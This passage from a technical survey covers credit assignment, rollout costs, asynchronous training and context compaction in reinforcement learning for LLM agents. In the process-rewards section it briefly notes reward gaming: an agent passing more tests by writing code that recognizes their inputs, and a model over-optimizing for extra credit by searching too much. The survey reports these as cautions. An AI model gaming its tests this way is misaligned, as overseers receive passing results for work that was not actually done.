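A call that narrows the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 receives a credit of 0.69, while one that narrows it from 5.1 to 5.0 receives only 0.02. The credits for all calls add up to log(first gap / last gap), so extra searches that add no evidence receive nothing. Because a search often helps only when the agent opens one of the results, Tao and colleagues also give each call a share of the credit for the next few calls. With this sharing, the credits no longer add up exactly to that total. They add the shared credit to the usual GRPO advantage, so that the final answer still counts.

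On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents, TRACE raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 7.2% to 35.6% and that of a 30-billion-parameter one from 8.4% to 42.6%. These gains are relative to the models before TRACE training, so they include any improvement that training on the final reward alone would have produced. Tao and colleagues also report earlier improvement and faster convergence. The method suits questions with one short answer. A software bug can have many correct repairs, so the probability of one particular patch would be a poor measure of progress.

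*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, has the model itself identify which turns mattered. Whenever its context fills up, the model writes a summary that cites the turns containing critical evidence. Since a model could cite everything, the training program checks the citations against other rollouts on the same question, matching turns whose searches returned largely the same documents. If at least two successful rollouts and no failed ones cite a matching turn, the turn gets extra credit. If at least two failed rollouts and no successful ones cite it, the penalty can increase. A turn cited in both kinds of rollout gets no boost.

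The table shows results on BrowseComp-Plus, averaged over three training runs. SUPO also uses summaries but gives all turns the same credit, and ECHO credits turns that the model chose to keep in its context.

| Method | Accuracy, 8 billion parameters | Average turns | Accuracy, 32 billion parameters | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.7% | 10.8 | 33.3% | 13.2 |
| SUPO | 32.1% | 13.4 | 36.9% | 40.8 |
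| ECHO | 32.1% | 62.6 | 41.4% | 45.8 |
| Self-Credit | 40.6% | 37.9 | 47.0% | 39.4 |

SUPO is a more informative comparison than GRPO, because GRPO had no way to clear its context. With the larger model, Self-Credit scored ten points higher than SUPO in about the same number of turns, which suggests that the credit assignment itself helped. The test set had only 83 questions, so Self-Credit's leads of 8.5 and 5.6 points over the best competing method equal about seven and five questions.

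The Self-Credit and TRACE scores are not comparable, even though the benchmarks have the same name. Before training, Yin and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 3.6%, half what Tao and colleagues' smaller model scored, so the test conditions must have differed.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

Developers can also reward progress directly, for example with a point for each test that passes. In mathematics, process reward models score every line of a solution. Some learn from sampled attempts to finish the solution from each line, and a line counts as correct if enough of those attempts reach the right answer. Agentic tasks rarely have such clear intermediate checks. For example, whether a search was worthwhile may depend on a page the agent opens ten turns later.

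Adding up step scores encourages the model to take more steps. Suppose a solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, for a total of 2.8. Five more harmless steps at 0.9 each raise the total to 7.3 without fixing the bad one. Zhang describes PURE, a method that uses the lowest step score instead of the sum. The padded solution then stays at 0.1, and the model can improve its score only by repairing the weak step.

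Another remedy is to reward changes in a measure of progress. If an agent gains a point when a test starts passing and loses one when the test stops passing, breaking and repairing the same function earns nothing overall. The forward-movement reward in *Super Mario Land* and the one-step credit in TRACE both work this way. The measure can still be wrong, because an agent can pass more tests by writing code that recognizes their inputs.

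Giving extra credit to actions that look useful carries a similar risk. When Yin and colleagues removed the stronger penalty for turns cited only by failed rollouts, the 8-billion-parameter model learned to search too much and failed to commit to an answer. Its accuracy fell from 40.6% to 26.5%, below that of plain GRPO. They suspect the model was over-optimizing for the extra credit.

### Branching from a saved state

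The most direct way to find out whether an action helped is to go back and try another. In the date-bug example, the training program could copy the container after turn 3. In one copy the agent edits the parser, and in the other it edits the function that calls the parser. If the policy then continues 16 times from each copy and succeeds 12 times after the first edit and 4 times after the second, the estimated chance of success is 0.5 higher with the first edit than with the second.

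That estimate has a standard error of about 0.15, which is small enough for such a large difference. Most actions make a much smaller difference. Measuring a difference of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.025 would take up to 800 continuations from each copy. Even the 32 continuations in the example would take more than two hours of container time, because each runs the four-minute test suite at least once.

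VinePPO applies branching to mathematical reasoning. It stops at points within a solution, samples several continuations and uses their average score in place of a critic's prediction. This avoids the bias a critic can introduce, but the number of extra continuations grows with the length of the answer. Running these continuations takes most of the extra compute, while saving the environment can be quick. Saving and restoring a sandbox takes well under a second, according to codepointer's figures for Kimi K3. Zhang found no systematic study of whether a fixed budget is better used for precise credit or for more rollouts with crude credit, but expects precise credit to be more worthwhile as rollouts get longer.

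### When credit can be identified

Zhang defines the credit for an action as the average reward after taking it minus the average reward after taking a specified alternative from the same state. This difference depends on the alternative and on how the model continues afterwards, so an action has no single true credit.

Zhang's first formal result is that the average difference in reward between branches is an unbiased estimate of the credit if the program restores the same state before each action and then uses the same policy, checker and time limit. The restored state has to include everything that affects the outcome. Feeding the old transcript to the model again doesn't restore a deleted file or a changed web page.

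The other result is that a text log may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a database is in one of two modes, A or B, with equal probability, and the log doesn't show which. The agent can use command A or command B. For some reason missing from the log, it always uses the command that matches the mode, and it always succeeds. Two different worlds would produce exactly this log:

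| | Command A succeeds in | Command B succeeds in | Effect of choosing A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Both modes | Mode B only | +0.5 |
| World 2 | Mode A only | Both modes | −0.5 |

In World 1, always using command A would succeed every time, and always using command B would succeed half the time. In World 2, the reverse is true. The log contains a mixture of A and B followed by success in both worlds, so a million more entries wouldn't help distinguish them. Running command B after restoring a database in mode A would do so immediately.

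Ordinary training on final rewards is still valid. When the policy samples its action from probabilities that depend only on text in the log, the choice can't be correlated with the hidden mode in ways the log doesn't show. Comparing outcomes then gives the right answer on average, though with a lot of noise. The problem arises when the log omits something that influenced the choice, or when a method compares steps that only look alike. For example, GiGPO can group two agents that see the same test output even though one of them deleted a file earlier. If that agent also tends to choose a different next command, the effect of the missing file may be wrongly attributed to the command.

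Zhang treats scores from critics, model judges and similar sources as predictions that still need checking against restored branches. The benchmark results suggest that these scores can improve training without that check, but a higher final benchmark score doesn't show that a method credited the right actions.

### Evidence from long rollouts

Most of the published gains come from small models and short tasks. ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online store, are among the most common tests and typically take 5 to 20 turns. According to Zhang, researchers have evaluated current methods at 5 to 30 turns, while software and desktop agents often need 50 to 100. Of 42 papers that Zhang checked in detail, only 10 reported repeated training runs. The papers also differ too much in models, data and budgets for a valid ranking of their methods.

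Self-Credit's averages of 38 and 39 turns are somewhat above this range. *Super Mario Land* is well above it, but it gives a reward at every turn. Hou and colleagues' software tasks gave only one reward, at the end, but the token limit probably kept most attempts well short of the 300-turn cap.

The strongest sign that critics can work on longer rollouts is their use in GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The DeepLearning.AI article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the developers switched to PPO with a critic that evaluates each attempt individually. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, lists Hou and colleagues' method, combined with compaction, as the technique for long tasks in both GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3. Compaction lets a rollout continue after its context fills up, so hundreds of turns are plausible. The developers kept the method for a second model, which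 suggests that they were satisfied with it.

Credit assignment may not have been the only reason to train GLM-5.2 with a critic, since training on single attempts also avoids waiting for a whole group to finish. The Decoder reports that Zhipu AI designed GLM-5.2 for coding jobs with thousands of steps, but this describes the model's intended use rather than its training. Hou and colleagues' published comparison with GRPO used a 30-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't show how much the critic contributed to GLM-5.2.

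## What each rollout costs in compute and waiting time

Better credit assignment lets a model learn more from each rollout, but the developer still has to pay for the compute and wait for the rollout to finish. Both the compute and the waiting time can grow faster than the rollout's length.

### Where the compute goes

A language model processes input much faster than it generates output. It can process thousands of tokens of a prompt or a tool's output at once because they are all known in advance. It has to generate its own tokens one at a time, and for each one the GPU (the type of chip that runs the model) must fetch the model's weights from memory again. One fetch can serve many rollouts running in parallel, so they share the time it takes.

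*PEARL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured the time a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model spent reading and writing tokens while it worked on SWE-bench. Over one interval, reading accounted for 96.7% of the tokens but only 26.5% of the time, so each token written took about 80 times as long as each token read.

The two kinds of work also suit different chips. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two NVIDIA H800 GPUs with six H20s, which together have roughly the same price. On a game with many turns, where most of the work was reading, the H800s, which are fast at arithmetic, took as little as 53% of the H20s' time. On mathematics with few turns and long reasoning, the H20s took 49% to 79% of the H800s' time because they can move more data from memory.

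Reading would cost far more if the model had to process its whole history afresh at every turn. Suppose a rollout has 100 turns and each adds 2,000 tokens. The model would read 2,000 tokens at the first turn, 4,000 at the second and 200,000 at the last:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million tokens

Serving programs avoid reprocessing earlier tokens by caching, or storing, their intermediate results. The model then processes each token once, for a total of 200,000. With 200 turns, the totals would be 40.2 million without caching and 400,000 with it.

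Even with caching, a long history adds compute, because a standard model compares each new token with all the stored ones. The stored results are also specific to one version of the weights, so Gao and colleagues' system recomputes them whenever it loads new weights during a rollout. In the example, eight evenly spaced recomputations would add 800,000 tokens of reading, for a total of a million.

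The stored results take up GPU memory, which limits how many rollouts can run at once. In the SemiAnalysis article *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) estimate the maximum by dividing the number of tokens that fit in memory by the average rollout length. Memory for 10 million tokens could hold 100 rollouts of 100,000 tokens or 10 rollouts of 1 million tokens. If each rollout still produced tokens at the same speed, the longer ones would also take ten times as long, so the same hardware would finish a hundredth as many per hour.

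Tools and checkers add to the time and hardware that rollouts need. Gao and colleagues timed training steps for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on software tasks, with 128 rollouts per step. A step without failures averaged 366 seconds, of which generation took 54%, the weight update 23% and starting the containers 15%. When containers failed to start properly, the average rose to 513 seconds, and start-up took 78% of the rollout time. The checker can also leave hardware idle. In a run that used a language model as a judge, the four GPUs reserved for the judge averaged 7.4% utilization.

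The weight update runs the whole transcript through the model again, forwards and then backwards. This takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as reading, so the update in the 100-turn example takes as much arithmetic as reading 600,000 tokens. Most of this work remains even if the tool output is masked, because the tokens the model wrote depend on that output.

### The price of one task

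In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues estimated what it would soon cost to generate the rollouts for one task. They took their projection of 500,000 tokens per attempt, 64 attempts per task, and the $15 per million output tokens that xAI then charged for its model Grok 4:

500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

That is $7.50 per attempt. Developers usually reuse tasks across experiments and final training runs, and five uses would bring the total to $2,400.

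At the same price, a rollout of 10 million tokens would cost $150, and 64 of them would cost $9,600. Five uses, each with 64 rollouts, would cost $48,000. A training run with 5.3 million rollouts, the same number as R1-Zero's, would cost about $40 million at 500,000 tokens per rollout and about $800 million at 10 million.

Some of the assumptions probably make the estimate too high. Erdil and colleagues use the customer price because a developer could sell the computing time instead of using it for training. That holds only if there are enough buyers, and the price includes any profit margin. They also charge the output price for the entire transcript, although much of an agent's transcript is tool output. If the model wrote 16% of the tokens, as in the search rollouts of *K2-Horizon*, the written part of a 500,000-token attempt would cost $1.20. Erdil and colleagues attribute their group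 size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1's training, but DeepSeek reports 16 responses per question for R1-Zero, which would reduce the $480 to $120.

On the other hand, the estimate leaves out containers, checkers, weight updates, abandoned rollouts, idle GPUs and the price of the task itself. The figure for 10 million tokens is even less certain, because an attempt that long would not fit in a million-token context window and would have to continue over several.

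### Waiting for the slowest rollout

In synchronous training, the program starts a batch of rollouts, waits for all of them to finish, updates the weights and only then starts the next batch. If three attempts at the date bug took 8.5 minutes and the fourth took 26, the fourth would delay the update by 17.5 minutes. Large batches make such delays more likely. If 1% of rollouts take ten times as long as the rest, a batch of 256 has a 92% chance of containing at least one.

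Actual rollout lengths vary at least this much. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the responses to mathematics problems ended within a few thousand tokens, while a few ran close to the limit of 32,768. In a large training run at Alibaba, Gao and colleagues found that the longest response in each step was more than five times the average, and the highest number of turns was more than 40 times the average. In one of Chen and colleagues' test runs at SemiAnalysis, one slow rollout took 7,500 seconds, just over two hours.

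The GPUs that update the weights are idle while rollouts run. Kang and colleagues found that this idle time took up 49.5% of each step in synchronous training on software tasks.

The estimated share of run time spent on rollouts depends on how the developer divides the hardware. Zhou and colleagues cite a figure of over 90% for generation. In Zhu and colleagues' software test, rollouts took 81.8% of the time, even with four times as many GPUs as the weight update. Gao and colleagues measured steps of 366 seconds, in which everything except the update took 77% of the time.

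Adding GPUs shortens rollout time only modestly. When Zhu and colleagues increased the number of rollout GPUs from 16 to 24, rollout time fell by only 10.3%, because each GPU served fewer rollouts but still had to fetch the same weights for every token. They estimated that even with unlimited GPUs, so that every rollout had its own copy of the model, rollouts would take 216 seconds, compared with 164 for the update. That estimate uses the average rollout, so a batch that had to wait for its slowest rollout would take longer.

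### Discarding or pausing slow rollouts

One remedy is to start more rollouts than the update needs and stop once enough have finished. This made rollouts up to 1.62 times as fast in Gao and colleagues' tests on mathematics with tools. But it wastes the work done on unfinished rollouts. Chen and colleagues discarded 60% of the rollouts they started in one run. The discarded rollouts also tend to be the long ones, so the model gets less practice at the tasks that take longest.

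Partial rollouts avoid discarding unfinished responses. Zhou and colleagues' method requests 512 responses, stops when 256 have finished and saves the rest. The next step resumes the saved responses before starting new ones. This produced 24% to 44% more tokens per second during rollouts with GRPO, and 8% to 11% more with DAPO. If generation takes 90% of the run time, a 44% increase makes the whole run 1.38 times as fast, and an 8% increase makes it 1.07 times as fast.

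The drawback is that different versions of the policy generate different parts of the same response. About 40% of the tokens in a typical step came from earlier versions. This didn't harm learning in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, where accuracy on AIME 2024 was mostly similar to that of ordinary training and sometimes higher. But the responses were single answers of at most 16,384 tokens, and none needed more than five versions of the policy to finish. They leave open what would happen with more versions.

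For agents, the program has to preserve the environment as well as the text. When Chen and colleagues tried partial rollouts on software tasks, each container had to stay available until its rollout resumed, and they counted the attempt as failed if the container crashed before then. A resumed agent also found files that an earlier version of the policy had half edited. Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the run's low success rate, but they did not test it separately.

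### Training while rollouts continue

Asynchronous training runs rollouts and weight updates at the same time on separate GPUs. If a batch of rollouts takes time R and an update takes time T, a synchronous step takes R + T, while an asynchronous one takes the longer of the two. The speed-up is therefore at most twofold, which it reaches when R and T are equal. In Zhu and colleagues' software test, where rollouts took 4.5 times as long as the update, overlap alone would make training only 1.22 times as fast.

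The new weights also have to reach the GPUs that are generating rollouts. The system can either let all current rollouts finish with the old weights or load the new weights while rollouts are in progress, as PipelineRL does. Chen and colleagues describe the second approach as the standard one in open-source training. The rollout GPUs then don't have to wait for the slowest rollout, but a long rollout again contains text from several versions of the policy. Chen and colleagues don't report a separate speed-up for this approach.

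Gao and colleagues' RollArt briefly pauses generation, loads the new weights, recomputes the stored context and continues. Sending a 32-billion-parameter model's weights between two GPU clusters would take 157 seconds if everything had to wait. RollArt reduced the delay to under ten seconds by doing most of the transfer in the background.

With that model, RollArt's steps were 2.05 times as fast as those of an improved synchronous system. Most of the gain came from asynchronous training, since a simpler system that trained on the previous step's rollouts was 1.52 times as fast as the synchronous one. RollArt was 1.35 times as fast as that simpler system and 1.31 times as fast as AReaL, an asynchronous system that Gao and colleagues rebuilt for the comparison. RollArt also matched each type of task to suitable GPUs, so these gains don't come only from how it updates weights.

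All of these comparisons used 128 GPUs. Alibaba also used RollArt on more than 3,000 GPUs to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for its coding product Qoder, but Gao and colleagues did not compare RollArt with other systems at that scale. Adjusting the caching and how the GPUs were divided made the first 25 steps of that run 1.66 times as fast. Even with asynchronous training, the longest step took an hour and a half, and the training GPUs spent up to 62% of a step waiting for enough finished rollouts.

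Zhu and colleagues' PEARL uses idle training GPUs for rollouts and returns them to training when the next update is ready. It also controls when reading and writing run on separate GPUs. Its throughput was 2.17 to 2.79 times that of an asynchronous system with a fixed number of GPUs, but PEARL could use up to 12 extra GPUs when they were available. Its throughput was at most 36% higher than that of a system with access to the same extra GPUs.

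Kang and colleagues' ThunderSync overlaps the two kinds of work without using old rollouts. GRPO can't calculate a rollout's advantage until the whole group has finished, but most of the computation doesn't depend on the advantage. Let Hᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of rollout i, added up over its tokens with any length weighting. The group's update is then proportional to

(Σᵢ RᵢHᵢ − mean reward × Σᵢ Hᵢ) / standard deviation of the rewards

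ThunderSync can compute Hᵢ and add it to two running sums as soon as rollout i has its reward, so it only has to combine the sums when the last reward arrives. On SWE-bench Verified, it matched synchronous GRPO's score up to 1.9 times as fast. With equal GPU time, it scored 2.47 percentage points higher than asynchronous training with a lag of one update. But ThunderSync can't make a step shorter than the step's slowest rollout.

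### One rollout per task

GRPO is awkward to combine with asynchronous training because a finished rollout must wait for the rest of its group. If one attempt takes an hour and another takes ten, the first is nine hours old before it can contribute to an update. Methods that use one rollout per task can train on each attempt as soon as it finishes, and 64 rollouts can cover 64 tasks instead of one. However, these methods need another way to judge whether a result was better than expected.

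SAO (single-rollout asynchronous optimization), the method Hou and colleagues used to train GLM-5.2, relies on its critic for this. To handle text from older policies, SAO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it. On software tasks, the update leaves out any token whose probability has fallen below a fifth of its original value or risen above four times that value.

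This filter accounts for much of SAO's improvement over ordinary GRPO. On the 2025 AIME with a code interpreter, GRPO scored 84.2% before collapsing at about 160 steps. Adding the filter raised GRPO's score to 93.5%. SAO reached 97.3% and remained stable for about 1,000 steps. Hou and colleagues do not report a speed-up, so it is unclear how much time the method saves.

*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses no critic. It subtracts the average reward of the whole batch from each rollout's reward, and every rollout in the batch comes from a different task. If 40% of the batch succeeds, a success has an advantage of 0.6 and a failure −0.4, regardless of how hard the task was. The method discards an entire rollout if the current policy's probabilities for its tokens differ enough from those of the policy that generated it. Discarding only the affected tokens eventually made training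 collapse, probably because the remaining tokens still followed text that the current policy was unlikely to generate.

FlashREINFORCE also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, the same step that encourages long wrong answers in GRPO. With a batch-wide average as the baseline, leaving out this division gave worse results. Failures were longer than successes, so they dominated the update when every token had equal weight. After about 150 updates without the division, the average response had grown from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens, and 45% of responses reached the length limit. Whether the division helps or harms therefore depends on the baseline.

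Hu and colleagues compared 128 tasks with one attempt each against 32 tasks with four attempts each, with the same method otherwise. Average accuracy on AIME differed by less than half a percentage point. On another set of mathematics benchmarks, FlashREINFORCE used half as many rollouts as synchronous GRPO and averaged 38.0%, compared with a published 36.3% for GRPO. It also made twice as many updates, which may have raised its score. Hu and colleagues don't report how much time the method saved and leave longer tasks, such as operating a desktop computer, to future work.

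### How much policy lag training can tolerate

Policy lag is the number of updates made since the version of the model that began a rollout. When several versions write one rollout, lag can also be averaged over its tokens. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, divide this average into two parts:

average lag = lag from generation + lag from waiting

Suppose the model writes a rollout at a steady pace over eight updates, and the finished rollout then waits for two more. On average, the tokens lag by about four updates when the rollout finishes and six when training uses it. Better scheduling can remove the two updates of waiting, but the other four come from the length of the rollout.

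Li and colleagues' method, PACE, discards surplus rollouts when too many are waiting. Discarding the oldest would remove too many hard problems, which tend to take longest. PACE therefore checks how much the policy's probabilities for the existing text have changed. If they have changed little, it gives less weight to the lag that built up during generation. On mathematics, PACE matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time.

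The most lenient rule of thumb comes from Taylor and Taylor, who said in a talk that a lag of up to eight updates is normally acceptable. They were describing their own company's experience and gave no data. The table shows the newer evidence.

| Source | Training | Lag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 32-billion-parameter model, several agentic tasks | Limit of 1 or 2 | A limit of 2 sped up early learning but slightly delayed reaching the target score |
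| Li and colleagues | 8-billion-parameter model, mathematics | Limits up to 8 | Larger limits slowed early learning, most of all at 8 |
| Hu and colleagues | 1.5-billion-parameter model, mathematics | About 4 | Stable for 6,000 updates |
| Hu and colleagues | 30-billion-parameter model, mathematics with Python | About 8 | Stable for 1,450 updates |

A lag of eight is therefore possible with suitable safeguards, but it can slow learning even when training remains stable. Chen and colleagues allowed a lag of up to 16 in two of their test runs, but they didn't compare different limits, so those runs don't show whether a limit that high is harmless.

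Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, explain why no single interval between weight synchronizations is safe at every learning rate. They trained small Llama models with ordinary GRPO and sent new weights to the rollout GPUs only once every S updates. The highest stable learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was roughly proportional to 1/S, so doubling S roughly halved it.

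This suggests that the important limit is how far the policy moves while it trains on old rollouts, rather than how many updates it makes. Lowering the learning rate can also delay a collapse without preventing it. Among runs that collapsed, halving the rate roughly doubled the number of updates before the collapse. Song and colleagues did not correct for lag, so methods that do, such as SAO, may tolerate more of it.

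### When more GPUs do not shorten training

A limit on lag sets a minimum duration for training on long rollouts. If training may use a rollout only when the model has had at most L updates since it began, then the run takes at least

number of updates × rollout duration / L

With ten-hour rollouts and a limit of eight, updates can happen at most once every 75 minutes. A run of 1,000 updates therefore takes at least 1,250 hours, or about 52 days. The table shows the same calculation for other limits.

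| Maximum lag | Time between updates | Time for 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 update | 10 hours | 417 days |
| 4 updates | 2.5 hours | 104 days |
| 8 updates | 75 minutes | 52 days |
| 16 updates | 37.5 minutes | 26 days |

More GPUs can run more rollouts at once, but they can't make a ten-hour rollout finish much sooner once it has all the hardware it can use. The developer could update the model more often by training on shorter rollouts in the meantime, but the ten-hour ones would then exceed the age limit before they finished. A system like RollArt, which aborts rollouts that are too old, would never train on them.

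The calculation measures lag from the start of the rollout. If the limit applied instead to the average lag over tokens, and the model received new weights throughout the rollout, updates could come about twice as often. Raising the limit from 8 to 16 would have the same effect. But if Song and colleagues' relationship held at this scale, each update would have to be half as large, so 1,000 updates in 26 days would change the model only about half as much as 1,000 in 52 days.

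The more updates a model needs, the more likely waiting is to become the main constraint. With ten-hour rollouts and a lag limit of eight, R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would take almost a year and a half. The model in ScaleLogic mastered some kinds of puzzle in fewer than 100 steps, which would take about five days under the same conditions. Extra GPUs can help up to a point because they make larger batches possible, and these are less noisy and may allow fewer, larger updates.

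Taylor and Taylor expect some rollouts to last for weeks. With one-week rollouts and a lag limit of eight updates, updates would be 21 hours apart, and 1,000 of them would take 2.4 years. They propose training on unfinished rollouts with the help of a critic, despite the critic's bias.

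## Splitting a task over several contexts or agents

At 2,000 tokens a turn, a rollout fills a 128,000-token context window after 64 turns and a million-token window after 500. To continue past that point, the harness has to clear out old material, or the model has to hand parts of the task to other agents. Both methods also keep each context short, so each token takes less compute to generate.

### Compaction in training

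Compaction replaces a nearly full context with a summary, so that the work can go on in a fresh one. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, describe a version that Zhipu AI used to train GLM-5.2. It works in a loop:

1. The model works on the task until fewer than 10,240 tokens of its context budget remain.
2. The harness adds an instruction to summarize the goal, the actions so far, important observations, unresolved errors and likely next steps.
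3. The model writes the summary.
4. The harness opens a new context with the system prompt, the summary and the two latest turns in full, and the model continues from there.

The files in the environment stay as the model left them. With a budget of 80,000 tokens per context and at most three compactions, one attempt can span four contexts, or up to 320,000 tokens.

The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the actions. Li and colleagues don't score the summaries separately, because a hand-designed measure might not reflect which details become useful later.

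*Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush) describes the same approach for Composer, a coding model from Cursor. The final reward applies to every token the model wrote in the chain of contexts. Under GRPO, if the model had compacted its context once during the successful attempt at the date bug, the search, the summary and the edit would all have an advantage of 1.73. Summaries that omit something important tend to come before failures, so training makes such summaries less likely.

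Training a model to work across several contexts requires few changes to existing methods. In *Beyond the Context Window*, Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026) derived a form of the policy gradient that lets standard training programs improve tool use and summaries together. Their method, SUPO, served as a baseline for Self-Credit. On complex search tasks, allowing more rounds of summarization at test time than in training improved the results further.

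### What a missing fact costs

Cassano and Rush describe how an early version of Composer adapted the video game *Doom* to run on a simulated processor. The task took 170 turns, and the model condensed more than 100,000 tokens into a summary of about 1,000. One line of the summary recorded that the simulator uses its own system call numbers, so a program built with the standard C library would not work. Without that line, the model might have tried the standard library again in the next context and hit the same error.

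To measure how much summaries matter, Li and colleagues changed only the model that wrote them for a 30-billion-parameter agent. On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 49.0% with the worst summarizer and 55.5% with the best, a difference of 13 tasks, even though attempts averaged only about one summary each.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, measured the effect of individual summaries by branching from a saved state. At each compaction, they restored the environment and let the agent finish the task nine times from the full context and nine times from the summary, without further compaction. The harm done by a summary is then

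harm = success rate from the full context − success rate from the summary

They prove that the expected harm, added up over all compactions in a run, equals the total loss in success from using compaction.

They applied this to 197 compactions in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and web applications. The agent needed more steps after the summary in 151 cases, but more than five extra steps in only 12. The measured success rate fell in 47 cases, and in 11 of them it fell by more than 50 percentage points. With nine continuations on each side, the difference has a standard error of up to 24 points, so many of the smaller drops could be chance. The large drops are harder to attribute to chance, and they suggest that a few bad summaries cause much of the damage.

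Compaction also made success less consistent. As the context got smaller, the share of tasks the agent solved in all three runs fell faster than the share it solved at least once. AppWorld keeps its state between steps, so an agent can often look up a lost fact again, but it doesn't always do so before running out of steps.

### Credit that passes through a summary

After a compaction, an earlier action can affect the result only through the environment, the summary and the few turns kept in full. A search that found the right document is useless if the summary omits the document and the model never looks for it again. If the attempt then fails, GRPO penalizes the search as much as the summary.

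Li and colleagues use a critic to give different tokens different credit. They process each context separately, which creates a problem with distance. If the program places the final reward at the end of every context, an action in the first one appears much closer to the result than it was. They correct for this with

corrected advantage = (γλ)^N × advantage within the context

Here γ is the discount factor, λ is the weight on later residuals, and N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments of the rollout. If γλ is 0.99995 and N is 20,000, the earlier advantage shrinks to 37% of its value. This is an approximation. An exact calculation would pass the critic's residuals back from each segment to the one before, so the program could no longer process the segments in parallel.

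With a 106-billion-parameter model, removing the correction lowered the score on the 200 SWE-bench tasks from 66.4% to 63.0%. Removing the equal weighting of tokens lowered it to 60.0%, almost the same as the starting model's score. Without equal weighting, a short summary counts as much as a whole context of work, and attempts with more compactions count more. A GRPO version modelled on SUPO reached 61.8%.

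*ECHO* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a short record of each turn instead of merging the history into one summary. When the context fills up, the agent chooses which records to keep. Each record is labelled with its turn's number, so the training program can trace it back to that turn. In successful rollouts, credit goes to the last stretch of work, the chosen records, the turns they came from and the choice itself. Failed rollouts produce no penalty.

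On BrowseComp-Plus, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 43.4% with ECHO and 36.1% with SUPO, and it took fewer turns with ECHO.

### Training with and without compaction

A harness can add compaction to a model that never trained with it. Li and colleagues tested whether this works well enough without the training, using GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters, 64,000-token contexts) and GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion, 80,000-token contexts). The table shows the share of the 200 SWE-bench tasks that the models solved.

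| Training | Flash, one context | Flash, with compaction | Air, one context | Air, with compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.3% | 50.5% | 57.8% | 59.8% |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 52.5% | 48.2% | 58.3% | 62.5% |
| With compaction, summaries left out of the update | – | 54.5% | – | 64.5% |
| With compaction, summaries included | – | 56.0% | – | 66.4% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the smaller model better in a single context but slightly worse when it worked from summaries. *ReSum* (2025) similarly found that the gains web-search agents made from standard GRPO did not carry over to working from summaries.

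Most of the improvement on SWE-bench came from practice at continuing from a summary. Training the summaries themselves added only 1.5 and 1.9 points, or three to four tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks, it added 7.8 points for Flash and 4.5 for Air. Each score is an average of three test runs, which don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

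Li and colleagues also trained Air without compaction in a 160,000-token window, where it scored 64.0%. The compaction-trained model scored 66.4%, a difference of about five tasks. This suggests that training on 80,000-token contexts can work about as well as training on contexts twice as long. It doesn't show that summaries are better than a full history, because the compaction-trained model could use up to 320,000 tokens in total.

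There is less agreement on how long a summary should be. Composer's summaries average about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 5,000 for a carefully written summarization prompt, and they halved the loss in performance from compaction on Cursor's own benchmark. In *CompactionRL*, however, summaries got longer and more detailed during training, and got shorter when the training update excluded them.

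### OpenAI's Codex models

OpenAI was early to announce a model trained this way. Its *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the coding model as the company's first "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. OpenAI says the model can work coherently over millions of tokens in a single task and worked for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. A month later, *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) credited compaction with improvements in long tasks.

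These statements confirm that compaction was part of the training, but they don't explain how. OpenAI could have rewarded whole chains of contexts, as Cursor did, or trained the model to imitate good examples of compacted work. The announcement also omits the number of contexts in a training rollout, and its 24-hour figure refers to work by the finished model.

### Splitting long rollouts for training

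RC3 (rollout chunking with context compression) shortens contexts during training but restores the full context when the trained agent is used. Yang and colleagues split one long web-research rollout into several chunks. At each boundary, a fixed rule keeps the question, the plan from the first step and the last few turns of reasoning, and discards all raw tool output. Because the rule is fixed, the model doesn't have to be trained to write summaries.

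This works because most of a research agent's context can be discarded. Raw tool output makes up more than 70% of the tokens, and the model has usually restated the useful parts in its own reasoning. Removing only the tool output from a 128,000-token context would leave about 38,000 tokens.

Before training, Yang and colleagues used the 103 questions of GAIA-103 to test the effect of hiding older tool output. One 30-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 72.0% to 73.5% and another's fell from 31.0% to 29.6%, a change of one or two questions in each case.

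Yang and colleagues report that RC3 nearly matches training on full 128,000-token rollouts at about twice the speed. The method may work less well for software tasks, because an edit often depends on the exact text of a file, which a model rarely repeats in its reasoning.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, deal with much longer attempts, in which a 106-billion-parameter agent reproduces research papers by writing and running the code. This can take more than 12 hours. They first trained the agent to imitate thousands of transcripts from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These transcripts were too long for the context window, so they cut each one into overlapping pieces and put the task description and the agent's reading of the paper at the start of every piece.

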